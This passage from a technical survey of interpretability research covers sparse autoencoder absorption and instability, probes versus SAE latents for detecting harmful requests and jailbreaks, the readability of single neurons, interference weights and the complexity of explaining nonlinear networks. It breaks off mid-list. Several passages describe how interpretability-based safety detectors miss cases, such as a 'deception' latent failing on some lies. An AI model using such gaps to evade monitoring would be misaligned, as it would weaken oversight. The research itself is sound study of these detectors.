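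Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem, which they call absorption. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to represent "starts with S" and is active on most tokens that do, but not on "short". A different latent, for the word "short", is active there and includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction along with its own. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so the total is similar. When they removed that component from the "short" latent, disabling the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on how well the model identified the first letter.

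Absorption occurs because it lowers the training loss. Suppose two features at right angles, P for the letter and C for the word, are both active at strength 1, and C never occurs without P. Representing them with separate latents incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between P and C reproduces the same activations at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined latent and switches off the letter latent whenever the word appears. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that each latent matched one feature when the features occurred independently, but that absorption appeared when one feature implied another.

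They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Concepts form hierarchies in nearly every domain, so absorption is a serious weakness if a latent is used as a safety alarm. A latent labelled "deception" might activate on every example its users try, yet fail to activate on one particular kind of lie.

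### A different dictionary from each run

If SAEs recovered the network's own features, two SAEs with different random starting weights should end up with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of such SAEs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions overlapped by at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents had good descriptions, so any single run misses features that a person would recognise.

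Older SAEs with a penalty on the sum of latents were more consistent with each other than TopK SAEs were. But TopK SAEs were better at recovering artificial features, so stability alone cannot show which type of SAE is right.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic account of the disagreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. (This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the dictionary was smaller, since they found more agreement between smaller SAEs.) The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions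 much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many.

The unstable latents from one run, taken together, covered much the same region of the space as those from another, so they were not just noise. Each SAE had apparently learned the same region but different axes within it. This is a smaller version of the rotated-basis problem, and here sparsity doesn't determine which rotation to use.

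### Against simple methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, tested them on a task defined without reference to interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to learn a single direction along which to read the concept. Both methods learned from 4,046 examples. The hard test used 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that neither method had seen.

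The probe scored 0.999 on the hard test, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The team had expected SAEs to do well on this test, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should have fewer accidental patterns to pick up. But the best single latent from the original SAEs did much worse than the probe and could not even fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could fit them, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

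Part of the problem was the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of requests, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The part that an SAE fails to reconstruct can evidently contain information a detector needs. The team later gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool.

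A single task could be unrepresentative, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on 113 datasets. They imagined a researcher who uses held-back examples to pick the best of five standard methods for each dataset. When they added SAE probes to the choices, the researcher would have picked them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

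*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), shows where part of the weakness comes from. It takes its 500 concepts for each test from the labels of published SAEs, so each concept has a latent that supposedly stands for it. Those latents scored 0.695 on detection. A simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it, then uses the difference as a direction, scored 0.942. But when Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used the same example texts to choose the best latent, the SAE scored 0.917. Most of the gap therefore came from bad labels rather than missing directions. However, the texts were fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

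Better selection of latents did not help with steering, where researchers push a model's activations along a direction to make the model write about a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the SAEs scored 0.165 with the published labels and 0.157 with the reselected latents. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this was unfair to SAEs. They chose and labelled latents by matching them to the tags people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several of the sites, steering scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a light form of extra training. It still scored below prompting. The tags were simpler than the published labels, which helped both steering and prompting, so the old and new scores are not quite comparable.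 Even so, the concepts now appeared in the steered text nearly as reliably as in the prompted text, which suggests that the new labels were mostly right.

Distributed encoding is hardly a barrier to detecting a concept if people can supply labelled examples of it. The probes worked on the raw activations, where the features are still mixed. Finding one good direction is enough to detect the concept, so there is no need to unmix everything else in the layer.

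### Finding a concept nobody asked for

Labelled examples are useful only to someone who already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. SAEs did worse than other methods in tests where researchers specified the concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players or making the model more sycophantic. In the work Peng and colleagues count as successful, researchers used SAEs to discover concepts they hadn't had to list beforehand, such as those that predict how many readers engage with a news headline or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The candidates included headlines about protests and speeches that criticise Congress for inaction.

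DeepMind's team had a small success of this kind in the same work that produced its negative result. One of the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probe as well, but doubted that it would have noticed the problem from the probe alone.

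Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets with tools simpler than SAEs, for example by checking which ordinary texts a linear probe responded to most strongly. An SAE's advantage is that it offers thousands of candidate concepts at once, and a person can check the interesting ones by other means. For this purpose, an SAE's dictionary need not be complete or unique, so differences between runs do little harm. But because runs differ, failing to find a latent for a concept does not show that the concept is absent from the model.

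### What is left after unmixing

An SAE describes the contents of one layer at one moment. It can partly undo superposition there, but it introduces some reconstruction error and produces a much longer list of parts. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs replaced 2,304 dimensions with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. This is useful for studying one token, which involves only the active latents, but less useful for understanding the whole layer, which involves all of them.

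The list also doesn't show what the network does next. Suppose a model had learned the payroll rule, which flags a file if it contains a contract or a tax form but not both. An SAE might show two separate latents, one for each document, and both would be active for a file that contains both. The SAE wouldn't show that they cancel out, because that happens in a later nonlinear step. Researchers have to find such effects by experiment or by modelling the step itself, as transcoders do by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

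Unmixing features does not name them either. If a layer contained the weighted mixture of twelve kinds of household spending, a perfect SAE would give it its own latent, and nobody would have a word for it. The labelling model would still produce a description, perhaps "grocery bills", because food has a large weight and the most active examples would mention it. This mixture differs from Peng and colleagues' "unknown" concepts, which the researcher had not thought of in advance but which may be entirely familiar once someone points them out. Features that lie on a circle or a curve pose another problem, since an SAE has to cover each one with several latents.

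## Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers need sparse autoencoders only if a network's own neurons are too mixed to read, and opinion on whether they are has changed twice. In 2020 *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, reported many understandable neurons in an image-recognition network, including dog-head detectors that drew on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In 2023 Anthropic judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved on to learned dictionaries. During 2026, researchers at three organisations went back to neurons and concluded that the field had given up on them too early, though how much too early is still in dispute.

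### Reading one step earlier

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the entries of an MLP block's update to the stream as the "neurons", instead of the activations that W₂ turns into that update. The entries are a poor choice because only the activations have a privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model they studied, each layer has 14,336 neurons and the update has 4,096 entries. One active neuron changes practically all of those entries, so counting entries gives thousands of parts where there is only one.

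To compare the two, they looked for circuits, which are small subgraphs of a network that account for a given behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". Their measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They kept the parts in a candidate circuit C working normally, fixed every other part at its average activation, and measured m again:

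faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(all but C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 because it performs the task alone. Confusingly, its completeness is 0 because nothing outside it can perform the task. Suppose m is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 1 with only the rest working. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.25, so the circuit is nearly sufficient, but the model has a partial backup outside it.

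Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries with the same scores. Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE latents, but a better way of choosing the neurons eliminated this difference.

Switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so researchers usually estimate every neuron's effect from slopes, meaning how fast m changes as each activation changes. In a nonlinear network, the slope at one point can be a bad guide to what happens further away. The standard remedy averages the slopes at several points. RelP (relevance patching), which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as another group, makes a simplified copy of the network for each input instead:

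- Each attention head keeps the proportions it had on that input.
- The rescaling step keeps dividing by the number it divided by on that input.
- Llama's version of σ, called SiLU, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP keeps the factor fixed.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities together, each gets half the credit.

With x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and SiLU gives 1.76. Using the true slope there, 1.09, would give x a credit of 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the whole output, while using the fixed factor gives it exactly 1.76. Similarly, if the network multiplies 3 by 4, using plain slopes would give each number a credit of 12, and halving makes the credits add up to 12. A neuron's attribution is then the difference between its activation on this input and on a contrasting one (such as "The parent" instead of "The parents"), multiplied by the slope of m in the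 simplified copy. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to select the neurons, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the original network, with its nonlinear steps intact.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. The model has 458,752 neurons at every position in the text, and a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice toward the 200. SAE circuits needed about as many parts, and SAEs also introduce reconstruction error, which using neurons directly avoids.

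This is close to an ideal removal test because only the units of description change. The network, the task and the nonlinear steps stay the same, yet the explanation needs about a hundredth as many parts. Distributed encoding was making explanations long, but researchers could avoid most of the problem by looking at the numbers before W₂ mixed them.

Agreement is an easy case, though, since m only contrasts two forms of one verb. When Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that Anthropic had found in another model by tracing circuits of learned features. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the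 expected way. The groups leave out the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cars, dogs and a second training run

A circuit can be small even if each neuron in it responds to several unrelated features. The best-known evidence that neurons do this came from InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog detectors in the next. *Zoom In* suggests that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

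One of those discoverers, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now rejects this interpretation. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that no later neuron reads the combination, so it wasn't storing anything. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

A retrained InceptionV1 is stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest networks merged related things, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds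 of car. If superposition were the rule, they should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

So a network with too few neurons doesn't have to mix concepts arbitrarily. But InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and a language model has far more to store.

In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through SiLU, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

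In this account, much of the remaining untidiness comes from neurons that start responding to related patterns as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think its triggers had nothing in common.

The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations were predictions that the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier text. This correction is fair, but a determined interpreter can find some link between almost any two triggers, so a neuron's label should also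 have to predict something.

### Labels that predict

Cammarata's colleagues tested labels in this way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The team kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations, where many of the odd triggers appear, therefore contribute little on average.

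They then sorted each neuron's activations by the circuits involved, according to which earlier parts drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single such role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

- A judge model that had only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
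- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Putting the strong predicted activations in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The written passages are the best evidence because they show that a description can be right about text nobody had collected. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, only about one in six of the passages the judge flags would activate the neuron.

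Neurons look less readable when the tools for describing them are weaker. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on a model designed so that only a few neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, described 100 of the sparse model's neurons from their strongest examples, then used each description to predict whether new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the passages did, and the predictions were right 86.6% of the time. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which must therefore have scored about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models differ as well as the tools, but a single look at a neuron's top examples probably underestimates how readable the neuron is.

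### One output with many triggers

A neuron can have unrelated triggers and still have only one effect, which is to add the same column of W₂ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers at Anthropic used this fact to re-examine the old objections to interpreting single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of its triggers had not mentioned the name.

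They used the J-lens, a tool that translates directions into words, to read what neurons add. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

This helps more with explaining what each part contributed to an output than with predicting when a neuron will be active. Someone who knew only the label "John" would not expect the neuron to be active for password crackers.

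In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents had. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, while SAE latents had mostly failed to match those methods.

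Each fact was still spread across many neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got the fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This is only half of distributed encoding, in which individual neurons would also lack a recognisable meaning of their own.

Some of this spreading is redundancy. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, which favour words that start with a vowel after "an". The team switched off nearly all of the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers and then removed members of the group. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the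 predicted probabilities stay the same:

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Testing one part at a time would miss the whole group, as it would the two redundant attention heads, even when the labels are clear. Other groups behave differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the figure from 0.05 to 7.37.

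Neat groups like these don't yet explain much. Shilov and colleagues used groups of up to 128 neurons and could account for what at least one layer contributed on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They could do this for twelve or more layers at once on 3.3% of prompts. Most groups involved common phrases or suppressed particular words, and under 4% involved retrieval and computation. The method looks only at the last token of each prompt, and its results vary with the data and thresholds, so it certainly misses some groups.

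### Clean on which text?

An average loss can hide serious damage on rare inputs. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the average is 2, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. Predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or 99 tokens in 100 could be unaffected while the loss on the hundredth rises by 5.8, cutting the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 330.

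Four days after Tigges and colleagues published, a pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), made a related point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The critic argues that the choice of test texts is crucial because researchers turned to interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The critic wants the methods tried on gibberish, jailbreaks, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that holds for encyclopedia articles might fail on a jailbreak, where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

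Discarding weak activations could also discard meaning. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, and each concept tends to activate a neuron within its own range of strengths. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* finds that neither neurons nor learned features describe a model's activity accurately while staying stable from one text to another.

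*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models have fewer unrelated meanings than those in ordinary (dense) models, and notes that each expert receives only the tokens its router sends it. A neuron that responds to "bank" looks simple if the router has sent all the sentences about rivers to other experts. Its label is then correct only together with a description of what the router does, which researchers also have to work out. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on routing.

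### A smaller share of a larger number

All the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' work come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for each model and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four dense families:

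| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% for Goodfire's model excludes its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made them look almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this check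 on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is.

The study counted neurons but did not label them, so none of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

The figure of 286,000 neurons is also compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200. The 200 explain why a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" in a few types of sentence, while the 286,000 keep all of its predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged. Even in a large model, a narrow question can have a short answer. But reading the labels of all the neurons behind a single token's prediction, at ten seconds each, would take almost 800 hours.

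### Where the mixing went

Superposition would remain even if every neuron were perfectly readable. All 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to a stream with 4,096 entries, so their directions must overlap, typically by about 0.016 if they are random. This slightly connects nearly every neuron to nearly every neuron in later layers, for a total of about 100 billion pairs.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. They point out that a perfect list of features would not remove these weights, because the features would still have to pass through the narrow stream. Interference weights can be large, so someone reading the connections could mistake them for part of a real mechanism. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's researchers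 had found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

This does little harm when we explain one output, since a connection from an inactive neuron has no effect. It is more worrying when we predict behaviour on new inputs. An unusual prompt might activate two neurons that never fire together on ordinary text, and a connection that had looked like noise would then affect the output.

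Neurons with many unrelated meanings now look like a much weaker barrier to understanding than most researchers thought in 2023, at least for strong activations in recent models. Encoding is still distributed in other ways, through redundancy and the connections between neurons. The main remaining difficulty in explaining a single output seems to be the number of parts, even though each has a plausible label. Size matters here because neurons in one layer help determine which neurons are active in the next. It didn't make the program that adds up a million payments hard to understand, because each payment has the same effect whatever the others are.

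## Nonlinear computation: why the effects of parts do not add up

In a network without nonlinear steps, every part has a fixed effect, like each payment in the program that adds up a million of them. Suppose such a network has 50 layers, and each layer multiplies its input by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights. The encoding can be as distributed as possible, with every input spread over all 1,000 units of every layer. But multiplying the tables together,

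W = W₅₀ … W₂ W₁

gives a single table of the same size that does exactly what the network does. If removing one input lowers an output by 2 and removing another lowers it by 3, removing both lowers it by 5.

Nonlinear steps between the layers prevent this multiplication. The usual name for the σ that turns negative numbers into zero is ReLU (rectified linear unit):

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, compare linear and nonlinear networks to show why nonlinear ones are hard to compress. A linear network with k layers of m × m weights can be described with m² numbers, whatever its depth. With ReLU between the layers, all km² numbers matter, and the complexity can grow exponentially with depth.

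Most recent language models use gated units, which compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The effect of one weighted sum therefore depends on the size of the other, even when the activation function σ doesn't cut off any values.

### One table per region

For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its number along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. If we hold this pattern of on and off neurons fixed, the network is linear again and reduces to one table. A linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs for which the same table applies. At the edge of the region, some neuron switches on or off, and a different table applies.

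Depth can produce a great many regions from very few neurons. For x between 0 and 1, the two-neuron layer

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Feeding the result into a copy of the same layer gives a graph that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Ten such layers have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons side by side in one layer give at most 21. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes the general construction, in which L layers of n neurons make n^L pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Depth does not always win, though. According to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), shallow networks can have more regions than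 deep ones if there are more inputs than neurons.

These are maximums, and ordinary networks fall far short of them. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, the number started at about one region per neuron and stayed close to that throughout training. They also added a little random noise to the weights of a zigzag network like the one above, and most of its pieces disappeared. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that exponential growth is guaranteed if every layer cuts every existing region into at least some fixed number of pieces. The neurons of an ordinary network evidently don't do this along a line.

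A line has only one dimension, however. Hanin and Rolnick expect the total number of regions to grow like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. If they are right, doubling the neurons in a network with ten inputs would multiply its regions by about 1,000. Nobody could read that many tables, even though each is as simple as a linear model.

### AND and OR

Explaining a single output might seem to require only one table, the one for the region that contains the input. But the table is valid only for changes that stay inside the region, and removing a part often leads out of it. Two tiny networks show what then goes wrong:

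AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

OR(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

| x, y | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1) both networks output 1. In AND, removing either input costs the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 2. In OR, removing either input alone changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to 0. For any function f of two such inputs, the size of the mismatch is

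f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between two binary inputs is the effect of turning both on minus the sum of the effects of turning on each alone. It is zero for every linear function, 1 for AND and −1 for OR. For the payroll rule, which flags a file with exactly one of two documents, it is −2.

Ablation, or disabling parts to see what changes, therefore gives misleading results when researchers disable one part at a time. When both inputs are on, they would credit the inputs of AND together with twice its actual output, and would conclude that OR uses neither input. The two redundant attention heads described earlier behave like OR.

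Slope-based attribution methods produce the same errors here. At (1, 1) the slope of AND is 1 for each input, which again gives a total credit of 2. In OR the slopes of the two neurons cancel, so both inputs receive zero credit.

Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit, average the effect of each input over every order in which one could add the inputs, so the credits do add up. But each input gets ½ in both networks, even though removing one input eliminates the output of AND and doesn't change the output of OR. A better check is to test adding inputs as well as removing them. Starting from (0, 0), switching on one input does nothing in AND and produces the full output in OR, which is the reverse of what removal shows. These tests are enough for two parts, but 30 parts have more than a billion combinations, and any of them could matter.

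### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

A clever method might find the right explanation without trying all the combinations. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied when this is possible. They compared three kinds of model that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting branches merge again; perceptrons, which apply a threshold to a weighted sum; and multilayer networks with ReLU.

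Suppose the model decides on loans from the answers on a form. Barceló and colleagues consider four questions about a decision:

- Minimum change: would changing at most k answers reverse the decision?
- Checking a reason: do these particular answers settle the decision, whatever the others are?
- Smallest reason: is there a set of at most k answers that settles it?
- Counting completions: if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a loan?

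| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, one can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, one can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. In a #P-complete problem, the task is to count the solutions, not just decide whether one exists.

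Finding the minimum change, meaning the fewest answers that must change to flip a decision, is easy for a perceptron because each answer adds a fixed amount to the score. We can rank the answers by how far changing each would move the score toward the other decision, then change the top k to see whether k changes are enough. In a multilayer network, ten changes that do nothing separately may flip the decision together, so ranking answers individually can miss them, and a form with 100 questions has about 17 trillion sets of ten.

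There is also probably no fast method that always finds the smallest input change that flips a network's output. ReLU neurons can compute AND as above and NOT as ReLU(1 − x), so a network can imitate any logic circuit, including one that encodes a hard puzzle. Barceló and colleagues use a puzzle called vertex cover, which is like posting guards at a town's junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. A network could have one input per junction, an OR for each street, and an AND over all the streets. With no guards its output is 0, and the smallest change that turns the output to 1 is the smallest set of guards that covers the town. A method that always found minimum changes quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

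Counting completions is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks, so linearity does not make every question easy. But an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy for perceptrons, while under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks.

Decision diagrams are nonlinear but still allow quick answers to three of the four questions, which fits Søgaard's claim that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. However, the table measures difficulty relative to the size of the model, and a tree is easy to analyze partly because its builder has already written out the cases, which can make it enormous. To decide whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on, a decision tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, because every path must check every input. A ReLU network can do it with 20 neurons by computing a zigzag function of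 the sum of the inputs. A decision diagram that merges branches is also compact for this task, but not for every task.

Depth can also make a problem harder. All the hardness results hold for networks with only a few layers, so the table does not separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale, which treats k as a small number, to show that minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result depends on a plausible assumption about the scale and a limit on the precision of the weights.

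These worst-case results show that questions about some networks, namely ones that encode puzzles, are hard to answer. Questions about a trained network may be much easier. Real inputs are also rarely yes-or-no answers, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable.

The minimum change to an input that alters a model's output may also be absurd, such as adding a salary for someone without a job. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) therefore adds a detector that decides whether an altered input is realistic. If the detector is a multilayer network, the minimum-change problem becomes NP-complete even when the model being explained is a small perceptron or decision diagram.

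It also becomes NP-complete when both the model and the detector are perceptrons. The proof uses the problem of choosing k numbers from a list so that they add up to exactly T. One perceptron can check that the total is at least T, and the other that it is at most T. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both at once is hard. Amir and colleagues also study only the worst case, and they assume that the detector already exists, though building one is hard in practice.

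Size makes a network harder to understand, as Søgaard argues, but nonlinear computation largely determines how fast the difficulty grows with size. Ranking a perceptron's inputs takes about twice as long when their number doubles from 20 to 40. With the same increase in a multilayer network, someone who has to try every combination of inputs must go through about a trillion instead of a million.

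### Addition on a clock

Worst-case results leave open whether people can understand the nonlinear steps of a particular trained network. The best-studied case is a network for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually learned to add the other pairs as well.

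They found that it does so by trigonometry:

1. The network places each number on a circle by representing a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It does this for several values of w, called frequencies.
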